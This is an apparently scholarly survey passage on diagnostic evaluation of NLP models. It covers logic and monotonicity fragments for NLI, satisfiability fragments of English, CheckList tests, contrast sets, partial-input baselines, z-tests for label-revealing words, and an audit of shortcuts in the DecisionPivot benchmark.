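These templates happen to test one of the HANS heuristics. "Bill visited Russia" is a complete clause of the premise whether or not Dave went to Israel, so a model that follows the constituent heuristic answers "entailment" both times and is right only once. But the templates also introduce a new shortcut, because affirmative hypotheses are never contradictions and negated ones are never entailments. If the three labels are equally common and the neutral hypotheses are half affirmative and half negated, a model that answers "entailment" to every affirmative hypothesis and "contradiction" to every negated one scores 67% without reading a premise. The negation templates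 avoid this problem because every hypothesis has the form "someone didn't visit somewhere".

Even when a template is correct, a programming or proofreading error can give an example the wrong label. In their overview of the fragments, Richardson and colleagues print a pair in which Laurie "has only visited Nephi" and the hypothesis is that she didn't visit Calistoga. They label it a contradiction, although their own template makes it an entailment. The error may be in the overview and not in the data.

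### Monotonicity: arrows and an ordering of words

Some positions in a sentence are upward: if the sentence is true, it stays true when a more general word replaces the one in that position. Others are downward, and there only a more specific word is sure to keep the sentence true. The quantifier decides which is which. "All" makes the noun after it downward and the verb phrase upward:

All↑ dogs↓ danced↑.

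To use the arrows, a program needs an ordering of words by generality. Richardson and colleagues wrote one by hand, in which poodle ≤ dog ≤ mammal means that every poodle is a dog and every dog is a mammal. In the premise "All dogs danced", "dogs" has a downward arrow, so the program may replace it with the more specific "poodles" to produce the entailed hypothesis "All poodles danced." Replacing "dogs" with the more general "mammals" goes against the arrow and produces "All mammals danced", which is neutral because the premise doesn't establish whether other mammals danced.

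In "Some dogs danced", the noun is in an upward-entailing position, so the results are reversed, and "Some mammals danced" follows but "Some poodles danced" does not. To answer both kinds of item correctly, a model must use the quantifier as well as the fact that poodles are dogs.

The verb and the quantifier have their own orderings, waltzed ≤ danced ≤ moved and all ≤ most ≤ some. The program can therefore chain several replacements, as long as it works out the arrows again after each one. One of the published pairs takes three steps:

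1. "All black mammals saw exactly 5 stallions who danced" entails the same sentence about all black poodles, because the subject is downward.
2. That sentence entails the one about "a black poodle", because "all" is upward and "a" is larger in the ordering.
3. After "a", the subject is upward, so "black" can become "brown or black".

The last step would have been invalid at the start, since a fact about all black mammals does not extend to brown ones. The phrase "exactly 5 stallions who danced" stays unchanged throughout because "exactly" does not allow replacement in either direction. The program marks this with an equals sign.

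The program generates contradictions with simpler rules, such as replacing "every" with "no". It builds the fragment from a short grammar, a lexicon of about 100 words and hand-written arrows for 14 types of quantifier. The simple version allows one relative clause per sentence and five quantifiers, while the hard version allows three clauses and all 14 quantifiers.

Richardson and colleagues note that the arrows are provably correct, given how they built the sentences. But the labels also depend on the ordering and the replacement rules, which that proof does not cover. For example, the ordering contains steel ≤ iron, which not everyone would accept. In the ordering, "all" also implies "some". This does not hold in standard logic, so a theorem prover would label the step from "all black poodles" to "a black poodle" neutral.

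Neutral labels can be wrong when the program chains replacements. "All dogs danced" entails "All poodles danced". A second replacement, against the arrow, can turn "poodles" back into "dogs". The result would be labelled neutral, but it is the original sentence, which entails itself. A generator must therefore check its neutral candidates against the sentences that the premise entails. The published outline of the algorithm includes no such check, though the program itself may have one.

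### Scores before retraining

The table gives 2019 results as percent accuracy. BERT, ESIM and DA were trained on ordinary NLI data, while the small networks were trained on the dataset they were tested on.

| Model | Training data | SNLI | Logic (average of six) | Monotonicity (average of two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | none | 34.2 | 34.6 | 34.0 |
| BERT | SNLI and MNLI | 91.0 | 47.3 | 62.8 |
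| ESIM | SNLI | 88.5 | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| DA | SNLI | 86.4 | 42.1 | 48.4 |
| Small network, hypothesis only | same dataset | 69.0 | 49.3 | 56.7 |
| Small network, premise only | same dataset | – | 44.3 | 57.4 |
| Small network, both sentences | same dataset | – | 52.0 | 59.1 |

BERT answered 91% of SNLI items correctly but fewer than half of the logic items. It scored 95.8% on Breaking NLI, a 2018 diagnostic set by Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg that depends on the meanings of single words, so the unfamiliarity of the logic items doesn't fully explain its low score on them.

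Richardson and colleagues trained the small networks to check the fragments for artifacts. They reasonably concluded from the low scores that the fragments are not trivial to solve, but the scores are also well above chance. A network that saw only the premise got 57.4% of the monotonicity labels right, compared with the 34% expected if the premise carried no information about the label. The above-chance scores do not cast doubt on BERT's failure, because BERT had not seen any fragment items and could not have learned their regularities, but they make success harder to interpret for models that train on the fragments.

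The low scores may also partly reflect a difference in how contradiction is defined. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, point out that "Alice is holding a dog" does not logically contradict "Alice is holding a cat", since she could be holding both. But NLI datasets contain many such pairs labelled as contradictions. A model that learned this convention from SNLI will get some neutral items wrong in a fragment with strict logical labels, even if it can reason. The published averages do not separate these mistakes from others.

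Richardson and colleagues also trained models on one fragment at a time, with no other NLI data. The models mastered nearly all the fragments, with counting the hardest. BERT still did well on monotonicity when every noun and verb in the test items was new. But these models scored below chance on ordinary benchmarks, so what they had learned was misleading outside the fragment. They did no better on a hand-written test that covers many of the same logical phenomena. Training an NLI model further on fragment items worked better, at least for BERT, which learned them with little loss of accuracy on MNLI.

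### Fragments of known complexity

Complexity theory can rank fragments by difficulty, whereas the design of these eight does not determine whether counting should be harder than conditionals. The theory classifies problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows, in the worst case, as the problems get larger. In work first presented at a conference in August 2024, Madusanka and colleagues used it to grade five fragments of English.

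Their items are lists of sentences, and the task is to decide whether a list is satisfiable, meaning that all its sentences could be true together. This also covers entailment, since a builder can add the negated hypothesis to the premises and test the whole list. For example, the list "All scholars love all artists", "Some artists are musicians", and "Some scholars love no musician" is unsatisfiable, because the scholars in the last sentence would have to love the artists who are musicians.

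Each of the five fragments includes the sentence forms of those above it in the table.

| Fragment | New feature | Example | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | "every", "no" and "some", with "non-" | Some non-artist is not a beekeeper. | NLOGSPACE |
| W | relative clauses | Every artist who is not a musician is a writer. | NP |
| V | transitive verbs | Every carpenter admires some writer. | EXPTIME |
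| Z | transitive verbs in relative clauses | Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician. | EXPTIME |
| A | pronouns that refer back | Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him. | NEXPTIME |

Satisfiability in each fragment is complete for its class, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. An NLOGSPACE problem needs very little memory. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. An EXPTIME-complete problem takes exponentially growing time in the worst case, and NEXPTIME-complete problems are at least as hard.

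Each sentence template again has a matching formula. For example, the program pairs "Every *p* *r*s some *q*" with

∀x(p(x) → ∃y(q(y) ∧ r(x, y))).

Filling the slots with *carpenter*, *admires* and *writer* produces the sentence about carpenters in the table and a formula with the same meaning. The program draws several templates at random, fills them from lists of 156 professions and 70 verbs, and sends the formulas to the theorem prover Z3, which determines whether they are satisfiable. The model sees only the English sentences and has to give the same answer.

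### Why random problems are often trivial

A correctly labeled item can still be easy. If a program draws many sentences about only a few nouns, two of the sentences will almost certainly conflict, because they repeatedly constrain the same nouns. With few sentences and many nouns, conflicts are unlikely. If a dataset mixes these two extremes, a model can do very well by comparing the number of sentences with the number of nouns, without working out what any sentence implies. This is a shortcut, like word overlap, but it comes from the sampling procedure rather than annotators' habits.

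Logicians knew long before language models that randomly generated problems are often easy. In 3-SAT, a standard puzzle of propositional logic, each clause offers three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C", and the aim is to make every clause true. Random instances are hard only in a narrow range around 4.17 clauses per variable, where about half are satisfiable and solvers tend to run longest.

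Madusanka and colleagues searched for the corresponding range in each English fragment. They generated random lists, measured how often they were satisfiable, and kept only the settings where the probability was between 0.35 and 0.65. A setting is the number of sentences per noun for S and W, and the other fragments also require the number of sentences per verb. Within this range, a model that always gave the more likely answer for each setting would be right at most 65% of the time.

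Other cues may remain. The chance of satisfiability also varies with the ratio of "some" to "every". Madusanka and colleagues plotted this relationship but did not use it to choose the range. The shape of the generated formulas can also be a cue. *Logic Satisfiability as a Probe for Inductive Biases in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how an existing collection of propositional formulas had to be rebalanced because models could exploit the direction in which the formulas branched.

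A problem may need little reasoning even when satisfiable and contradictory lists are equally likely. Schlegel and colleagues had also chosen settings where about half of the lists were satisfiable. When a list of 15 to 30 sentences was contradictory, the prover needed an average of only 3.50 of them to show it. For lists of 30 to 45 sentences the average was 3.58, so most of the extra sentences were irrelevant to the contradiction. Madusanka and colleagues found that their prover took much longer on problems in the chosen range than on problems sampled at random, but they acknowledge that some of their items are probably still trivial.

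For simple fragments, Schlegel and colleagues found a way to set the difficulty directly. Take these four sentences:

- Every artist is a beekeeper.
- Every beekeeper is a carpenter.
- No carpenter is a dentist.
- Some artist is a dentist.

The first three sentences form a path from *artist* to *beekeeper* to *carpenter* to *not a dentist*, and the fourth contradicts the end of the path. In this fragment, every contradiction arises from paths of this kind. A builder can choose a path length, hide the path among random sentences, and check that the random sentences don't create a shorter contradiction. Reversing one link gives a satisfiable list that looks almost the same. If the second sentence becomes "Every carpenter is a beekeeper", the artist who is a dentist need not be a carpenter, so the sentences no longer conflict.

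### How models did on satisfiability

Madusanka and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large and DeBERTa-v3-large on each fragment separately, using 120,000 problems per fragment. They also trained T5 on all five fragments together, with 600,000 problems in total. The last two columns give the accuracy of T5 trained on a single fragment and tested on problems with more nouns and verbs than those in its training data. All figures are percentages, and guessing gives 50%.

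| Fragment | DeBERTa, one fragment | T5, one fragment | T5, all fragments | T5, larger problems (16–20 nouns and verbs) | T5, larger problems (over 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 89.0 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 71.3 |
| W | 78.6 | 80.7 | 85.0 | 75.3 | 71.2 |
| V | 77.2 | 79.5 | 83.7 | 69.0 | 68.9 |
| Z | 75.2 | 75.1 | 83.3 | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| A | 70.9 | 70.1 | 82.2 | 64.3 | 58.0 |

Accuracy falls as the complexity class rises. Madusanka and colleagues suggest that longer inputs contribute to this, but length cannot explain the whole order. W has the longest problems, averaging 129 words against 97 for V, yet both models did better on W than on V. Complexity does not explain everything either, because T5 scored four points lower on Z than on V, which is in the same class. The wording may contribute to this gap, since Z puts a verb and its object in the relative clause.

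Training on all the fragments together almost removes the differences. T5's score on A rises by 12 points, to within five points of its score on S. Simple sentences probably settle many of the problems in A without the full power of the fragment, an explanation that Madusanka and colleagues also give. A complexity class describes the hardest problems that a fragment can express, and a random sample may contain few of those.

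The earlier study by Schlegel and colleagues is further reason not to read the ranking too literally. It averaged the scores of three fine-tuned models and found no match between accuracy and complexity. The models scored 76% on a fragment with the same sentence forms as S, and 74% on one in EXPTIME. They did best, at 94%, on a fragment that is harder in theory than S and has relative clauses but no "not" inside them.

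Schlegel and colleagues sorted contradictory lists by the length of the prover's proof. Models trained on ordinary random problems recognised 93% of the contradictions with short proofs (up to 12 lines) and 68% of those with long proofs (42 lines or more), averaged over five fragments. Models trained on contradictions with longer proofs recognised 92% of those with long proofs but only 59% of those with short ones. A model that had learned a general method for finding contradictions from difficult cases should not fail on easy ones. The models seem instead to have learned what the contradictions in their training data looked like.

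Results on the problems with hidden paths support the same conclusion. RoBERTa, trained on paths of two to six links, scored 96% on a test with paths of up to ten. It scored only 54% on ordinary random problems from the same fragment, even though its training had included every kind of contradiction they contain.

Madusanka and colleagues also asked models to solve smaller problems without fine-tuning or worked examples. GPT-4 did best, far ahead of ChatGPT, and was the only model clearly better than guessing. LLaMA-2 often failed to answer "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", so the researchers gave it an example and asked for "True" or "False" instead. It then followed the format but did no better than chance. The prompts asked for the answer alone, which gave the models little chance to reason in writing. These models first appeared in 2022 and 2023, so their scores don't show how well current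 systems would do.

A later fragment adds numbers. *Unravelling the Logic* (Madusanka, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences such as "At most 25 doctors are artists" and "At least 100 engineers are artists". If at most 35 non-doctors are also artists, there can be at most 60 artists in total, which contradicts the second sentence. To label such lists, a program sorts people into groups, one for each possible combination of professions, and assigns a variable to the number of people in each group. Each sentence then becomes an inequality. For instance, "At most 25 doctors are artists" limits the total size of all groups that are both doctors and artists to 25. The list is satisfiable exactly when some set of whole numbers meets all the inequalities.

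After fine-tuning, models could solve problems like those they had trained on. They generalized only partly to new nouns or larger numbers, and less well to problems with more professions or added irrelevant sentences, though even then they often stayed well above chance. These results support only the claim that fine-tuning of this kind did not teach these models rules they could apply reliably to new problems. *Reasoning with Natural Language* (Batawala Acharige, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, draws the broader conclusion that such models are still unable to learn the rules of inference.

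### Compared with starting from a heuristic

HANS can identify a particular shortcut because the shortcut predicts a known wrong answer for each conflicting item. When BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps, it was giving that answer every time. Its 47.3% on the logic fragments shows that it could not reliably give the logically correct answers, but not what it was doing instead. It may have been relying on word overlap, treating negation as a sign of contradiction, applying SNLI's looser idea of contradiction, or guessing.

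A fragment can expose a weakness that nobody suspected. A researcher looking at the MNLI counts would have had no reason to test whether a model can count the people Nellie visited. A fragment's builder can also vary the difficulty while keeping the sentence forms the same, whereas each HANS template has a fixed structure.

Researchers can recover some of the missing information if they sort a fragment's items by the answers different shortcuts predict. In the conditional fragment, for example, the constituent heuristic and a reliance on negation words lead to different wrong answers. The individual answers would show this difference, which an average over six fragments hides.

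Schlegel and colleagues similarly tested the effect of path length. After training on random problems, RoBERTa did best on paths of two links, such as "All *p* are *q*", "All *q* are *s*" and "Some *p* are not *s*", and did not generalise to longer ones. After training on problems with long proofs, it did best on paths of five links and did worse on shorter and longer ones. This suggests that it was recognising patterns of a familiar length instead of following the links one by one.

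## Paired items and checks for new shortcuts

In HANS, "The actor and the professor shouted" entails "The professor shouted", but "The actor near the professor shouted" does not. If a model accepts both inferences, sentence length and the wording of the hypothesis cannot explain the mistake, because they are practically the same in both items. An average score over varied items seldom rules out other explanations so clearly.

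Linguists call two words a minimal pair if they differ in a single sound and in meaning, as "bat" and "pat" do. Designers of diagnostic sets apply the idea to whole texts by changing only one feature and comparing the model's answers to the two versions.

### Three types of test in CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that adapts the software engineering practice of judging a program by its outputs without looking inside it. The tester lists the capabilities a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each. The table shows one test of each type for Google's commercial sentiment analysis service, which rates how positive or negative a text is. The results date from November 2019.

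| Test type | What the tester does | Correct behaviour | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple items with known answers, such as "I didn't love the food" | The answer is "negative" | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Changes a detail that should not matter, such as Cuba to Canada in a tweet to an airline | The answer stays the same | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change with a predictable effect, such as adding "You are lame." | The rating does not become more positive | 34.6% |

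Only minimum functionality tests always need correct answers prepared in advance. The other two types usually compare a model's answers before and after a change, so testers can run them on unlabelled text. But such tests can be easy to pass. A system that rated every text "neutral" would pass both the Cuba test and the "You are lame" test.

A labelled test has a similar weakness when all its items have the same answer. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. It made no mistakes on pairs such as "How can I become a biased person?" and "How can I become a person who is not biased?", which differ in meaning. But it failed 88.6% of pairs such as "How can I become a positive person?" and "How can I become a person who is not negative?", which the test counts as equivalent. A model that answered "different" whenever only one question contained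 "not" would get every pair of the first kind right and every pair of the second kind wrong. RoBERTa's perfect score on the first kind is therefore poor evidence that it understood negation.

A high failure rate can also come from a mismatch between the test and the model. BERT failed on 94.6% of short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." Because its training data had only positive and negative labels, the testers counted a probability between one third and two thirds as "neutral", an answer BERT had never learned to give.

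### Editing real sentences with a program

CheckList users often write their items from scratch, but Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) mostly edited existing ones in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They first examined a sample of 100 mistakes by one of the best MNLI models of the time and attributed 29% of them to word overlap and 13% to negation words. They then wrote programs to produce many items that might cause the same mistakes.

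Some of the edits add a statement that is always true, which doesn't change what a sentence entails or what entails it. The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which lowers the share of words it has in common with the premise. The negation test adds "and false is not true" instead. The correct labels stay the same, but the accuracy of the model that had supplied the mistakes fell from 74.2% on the original matched items to 47.2% on the overlap test and 39.5% on the negation test.

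Naik and colleagues present the negation and overlap tests separately, but the overlap test can also serve as a control for the negation test. The model scored 35 points lower on the negation test than on the original items. It scored 27 points lower on the overlap test, which adds an odd clause without a negation, so the words "false" and "not" account for only about 8 points of the drop. Across all six models they tested, scores on the matched items were 3 to 10 points lower with the negation than with the overlap clause.

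Another program replaced a word with its opposite to produce contradictions, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The six models scored between 6% and 36% on these items in the matched data, where guessing gives 33%. Since the two sentences share nearly all their words, the low scores fit the overlap heuristic. But swapping in an opposite does not always create a contradiction. When three annotators checked 100 items, at least two agreed with the label on only 86%. Label errors on this scale could explain some of the models' mistakes but not most.

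Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg used simpler items in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018). They made each hypothesis by replacing a single word or short phrase in the premise, such as one musical instrument with another, and used only vocabulary found in SNLI. The sentence structure stays the same, so the answer depends on what the replaced words mean. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) reports scores of 65.1% and 65.6% for two models trained on SNLI. A year later, BERT reached 95.8% after training on both MNLI and SNLI. But it still failed nearly all the conflicting items in HANS, which require a model to work out relations such as who visited whom.

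### Contrast sets

A program can only make edits whose effect on the label follows from a rule. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers who knew a dataset well edited its test items by hand, making small changes that usually altered the correct answer. One editor turned a negative film review positive by calling the gags "hilarious" and saying the film succeeded, rather than failed, in creating a deep connection with its audience. The rest of the review stayed much the same.

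Formally, a contrast set for an item *x* is a sample of items *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε, where *d* measures how different two inputs are and ε is a small limit. In practice, *d* had no formula, and the editors judged whether a change was small. They worked without consulting a model's answers, because they might otherwise have collected failures peculiar to that model. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 items took about 17 to 50 hours.

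The table gives results for five of the ten datasets, in percent. The DROP scores include partial credit for partly correct answers. The last column shows contrast consistency, Gardner and colleagues' term for the share of sets in which the model got the original and every edited version right.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Original items | Edited items | Whole sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
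| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Whether a sentence is true of two images | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English | Which word a phrase belongs to | Biaffine + ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The scores could be lower simply because the edited items are harder. To check this, team members who had not made the edits answered at least 100 original items and their edited counterparts from each of four datasets. Their accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on the film reviews. On Quoref, a set of questions about who or what a text refers to, it fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model. Greater difficulty may therefore explain a good part of the model's drop on Quoref, but hardly any of its drop on the reviews.

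The last row of the table shows how a pair can reveal a model's shortcut. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of cases, although it scores 95.7% on a standard parsing benchmark. Gardner and colleagues conclude that its output depended mostly on the words "demanded talks with" and not on what came after them.

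### Realism against control

Edited examples keep the variety of real text and also its artifacts, which can be useful. If a telltale word stays in place while the correct answer changes, a model that relies on that word will get one of the two versions wrong. The editor does not need to know which word it is. Hand editing also works for tasks that nobody can write complete rules for, such as judging film reviews.

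Editing existing text gives the designer less control than writing items from a template. An editor who reverses the sentiment of a review changes several phrases at once, so a failure doesn't show which of them the model misread. Automatic edits can produce wrong labels, as the antonym test shows. With a template, the designer knows the label and the construction, and can balance the vocabulary. But items from one template all test the same construction, and their language may be unlike anything users write. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend writing tests from scratch for phenomena that are rare in existing data or hard to separate from other features in it, though they acknowledge that such tests often have low coverage.

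The approaches complement each other because an edited set can show that a model's score depends on something other than the intended feature, and templates can then isolate the cause.

### Items written by language models

*SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, LLaMA2 7B, to search for weaknesses that test designers might not think of. The model wrote 100,000 sentences, each starting from a few words sampled from film reviews. LLaMA2 and a smaller sentiment model then classified every sentence, and a program picked out the 10,000 on which their probabilities differed most. People looked for patterns in these sentences and turned the patterns into 12 groups of templates.

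One pattern was "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." A version of RoBERTa that scored 92.4% on a standard sentiment test got 10.2% of such items right. On the reverse pattern ("I thought this book was nice. I was wrong."), it scored 57.3%, close to guessing, according to a table by Zhao and colleagues, although they describe the models as highly accurate on that pattern. The model apparently could not handle this kind of reversal in either direction.

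A search based on disagreement misses sentences on which LLaMA2 and the smaller model make the same mistake, because their probabilities will be similar. LLaMA2 scored 93.0% on the standard test, barely above RoBERTa, so it was not a very reliable check on the smaller model. Human reviewers could correct LLaMA2's own errors, but they never saw most of the mistakes that the two models shared. Language models can also introduce new artifacts, as GPT-4 did when it wrote NLI hypotheses.

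*DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests models on choosing from a fixed list of options, for example to decide whether an AI system may carry out a request. A program generates the cases and calculates the answers. The researchers used a language model only to rewrite eight types of case as e-mails, support tickets or memos, and they report that every fact was checked.

Rewriting the generated items in a less artificial style changed the overall scores of four models by between −0.2 and +1.2 points, but it changed 5.8% to 13.9% of their individual answers. Template text may therefore be adequate for comparing models, but a model's answer to a single item is much less dependable. The rewritten cases were no more complicated than the originals, so the result does not show how the models would handle real correspondence.

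### Shortcuts inside a diagnostic set

Correct labels and careful rules do not prevent new artifacts. The numerical stress test by Naik and colleagues is an example. Its programs start from a sentence such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" and work as follows:

- For entailment, they change the number in the hypothesis and add "more than" or "less than", as in "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement."
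- For contradiction, they either change the number or add "more than" or "less than" to the original number, with equal probability.
- For neutral, they swap the premise and hypothesis of an entailment pair.

A model could do well on these items without comparing any numbers. It could answer "neutral" if the premise contains "more than" or "less than", "entailment" if only the hypothesis does, and "contradiction" otherwise. If the three labels are equally common and the original sentences don't contain these phrases, this rule gets all the neutral and entailment items and half of the contradictions right, for a score of 83%. The models that Naik and colleagues tested had trained on other data and scored between 21% and 31%, so they were not using this rule. A model that trained on the stress test could easily learn it.

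A shortcut can also come from the way researchers define the correct answer. In some recent benchmarks, a model must find the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines five of them. On one, τ-bench, replaying the agent's run could confirm a decisive mistake in only 11.1% of failures. For most of the other failures, the label marks the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right. On the confirmed failures, rules based only on a step's position do little better than chance.

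### Testing for words that give away the answer

A designer can look for some shortcuts with a statistical test. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the strict assumption that no single word in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label. "Amazing" is more common in positive reviews, but a competent reader also considers negation and sarcasm.

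They also show how a small bias in collecting data creates an artifact. Suppose a word is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but people discard a fraction *r* of the negative ones that contain it. The positive share of the remaining reviews with the word is

1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

If people discard a fifth of them, the share is 56% instead of 50%. Collecting more reviews in the same way makes this bias easier to detect and easier for a model to learn, but doesn't remove it.

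To test a word, the designer counts the *n* items in which it occurs and the share *p* of them that have a given label. With *p*₀ as the share expected without bias, the test statistic is

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*).

The *z*-statistic measures how many standard errors the observed share lies above the expected one. Suppose a word occurs in 400 items of a dataset with three equally common labels, and half of those items are contradictions. Then *p* = 1/2 and *p*₀ = 1/3, so the standard error is √((1/3 × 2/3) / 400) ≈ 0.0236, and *z* ≈ 0.1667 / 0.0236 ≈ 7.1.

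A designer who tests thousands of words will find some high values of *z* by chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, the number of words in SNLI, which raises the threshold for *z* to about 5. The word in the example is clearly above this threshold. If it had occurred in only 40 items, with the same share of contradictions, *z* would have been 2.2 and the test would not have flagged it.

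Pointwise mutual information, the measure used in the 2018 work on SNLI, depends on the proportion of a word's items that have a given label (*p*) but not on the number of items containing the word (*n*), so it favours rare words with a strong bias. The *z* test also detects common words with a slight bias. A word that occurs in 40,000 items, 36% of them with the same label, has a *z* of about 11. In SNLI, the words with the highest *z* for "neutral" were "for" and "to", which few people would suspect.

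Models do pick up such cues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a relative of BERT, after it was trained on SNLI. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the input was one of the 50 words with the highest *z* for that label than when it was one of the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

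A high *z* is not always a fault in a diagnostic set. If every item with "near" is a non-entailment and every item with "and" is an entailment, the statistical test will flag the words the designer wants the model to respond to. But the model could then pass by memorising which word goes with which label. The designer can prevent this by adding items such as "The actor near the professor shouted" with the hypothesis "The actor shouted", which is an entailment.

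Gardner, Merrill and colleagues also applied the test to two of the contrast sets. Their theory predicts that editing removes single-word cues if an edit changes the label about half the time, whichever words it alters. In BoolQ, edits typically changed the label 43% of the time, and almost no word in the edited questions had a significant bias. In IMDb, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many biased words as the originals. This makes sense because an editor who turns a bad review into a good one will use the same words of praise as other reviewers. The BoolQ set has only 339 edited questions, however, so the test could easily miss a moderate bias there.

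### Hiding part of the input

Cues can also consist of many weak signals that no single-word test would flag. These can be revealed by partial-input baselines, which extend the hypothesis-only models of 2018 to any part of an item.

A low score does not show that the set is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrate this with an artificial dataset. They add one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the two together determine the label:

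| Code word in premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains all three labels, so neither code word predicts the label on its own. In the version of the dataset whose items contain only code words, a model that sees one side can do no better than chance, but a model that sees both can score 100% by memorising the nine combinations.

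Feng and colleagues found a similar, weaker pattern in SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypotheses scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. One of these items had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", and the added noun was "camera". In the training data, children in front of cameras tend to be smiling, so the model correctly answered "contradiction".

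They call the extra noun an artifact because it looks useless to a person. That is convincing for "camera" but less so for "train" in another example, where it helped the model accept that a boy was playing with toys. The premise mentions a toy train, so the noun is relevant evidence. Some of the 15% may therefore reflect reasonable guesses.

A high score, as in the 2018 work, doesn't show whether a model that sees the whole input uses the cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with proposing to test this by changing the inputs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same principle to models that look for an agent's mistake. It moves one cue within the record of the agent's run without moving the mistake, so any change in the model's answer must be due to the cue.

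### An audit of DecisionPivot

DecisionPivot is a current benchmark that combines these methods. Its generated part has 7,800 items in 13 task families of 600 each. Most families consist of groups of cases that differ in one decisive detail. In one pair, a customer wants a product whose price plus shipping is less than 500.84 Swedish kronor. The product costs 476.80, so the answer is yes when shipping is 24.03 (a total of 500.83) and no when it is 24.05 (a total of 500.85). A researcher who had not read the generator wrote a separate program to solve each family, and each program's answers matched all 600 in its family.

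Zhuang and colleagues looked for shortcuts by training bag-of-words probes, classifiers that count words and ignore their order. They trained separate probes on the answer options, on the question with the options, and on the description of the case. They also tested whether the length of the description predicted the answer. All of these tests scored close to chance. For example, in the family of items about whether a proposed call to a software tool is correct, the probe trained on the case description scored 52.7%, where guessing gives 50%.

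The paired design makes such results likely. When two cases with opposite answers differ only in a shipping fee or in the order of two steps, they contain almost the same words. A classifier that counts words therefore has little chance of separating them, even if the items contain other shortcuts.

A more specific check found a large shortcut in the tool-call family. To answer properly, a model has to compare the call with both the user's request and a schema, a formal description of the inputs that the tool accepts. Checking the call against the schema alone gives the right answer on 550 of the 600 items (91.7%). The invalid calls contain six types of error, with 50 items each, so this score is consistent with a rule that misses only one type.

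Zhuang and colleagues revised ten of the 13 families after their audit. The table gives four examples.

| Task | Problem in the original version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a room booking | A simple check of hours, seats or equipment settled 60% of the invalid bookings at the two harder levels | Reduced the share to 30% and 15% |
| Put waiting cases in order | Sorting by priority class first gave the answer in 37% of the easiest items, against 20% by chance | Made class the first stated rule at that level and limited the shortcut at the others |
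| Decide whether a series of steps reaches a goal | In 66 negative items, no step touched the condition that failed | Removed the shortcut |
| Apply a written policy | Some rules made no practical sense, such as approving a case because consent was missing | Made the rules match the risk |

The last revision shows that realism can conflict with control over shortcuts. In the revised policy items, the case that looks least risky is the one to approve 44% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Making the rules sensible may well have created or strengthened this cue, since sensible policies tend to approve low-risk cases. The schema shortcut also remains in the revised items.

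The changes had little effect on how 20 model configurations ranked, with a correlation of 0.986 between the rankings before and after the revision. The defects that Zhuang and colleagues repaired had evidently not favoured particular models much, though a shortcut that helps all models equally would also leave the ranking unchanged.

### Scoring by pair

Suppose a model answers yes to both versions of the shipping question. It gets one of them right, so its item accuracy is 50%, although it has not responded to the only detail that matters. DecisionPivot therefore also reports pair accuracy, the share of groups in which every answer is correct. With *G* as the set of groups,

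pair accuracy = (1 / |*G*|) × Σ (over groups *g*) Π (over items *i* in *g*) *c*ᵢ,

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if the model gets item *i* right and 0 if it does not. One mistake makes the whole product zero, so the model that always answers yes scores 0%. Guessing also earns less, with an expected score of 25% on a pair of yes/no questions.

For pairs with two opposite labels, simple arithmetic can show what kind of mistake a model makes. Let *a* and *b* be its accuracies on the two halves of the pairs. Then

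(share with both right) − (share with both wrong) = *a* + *b* − 1.

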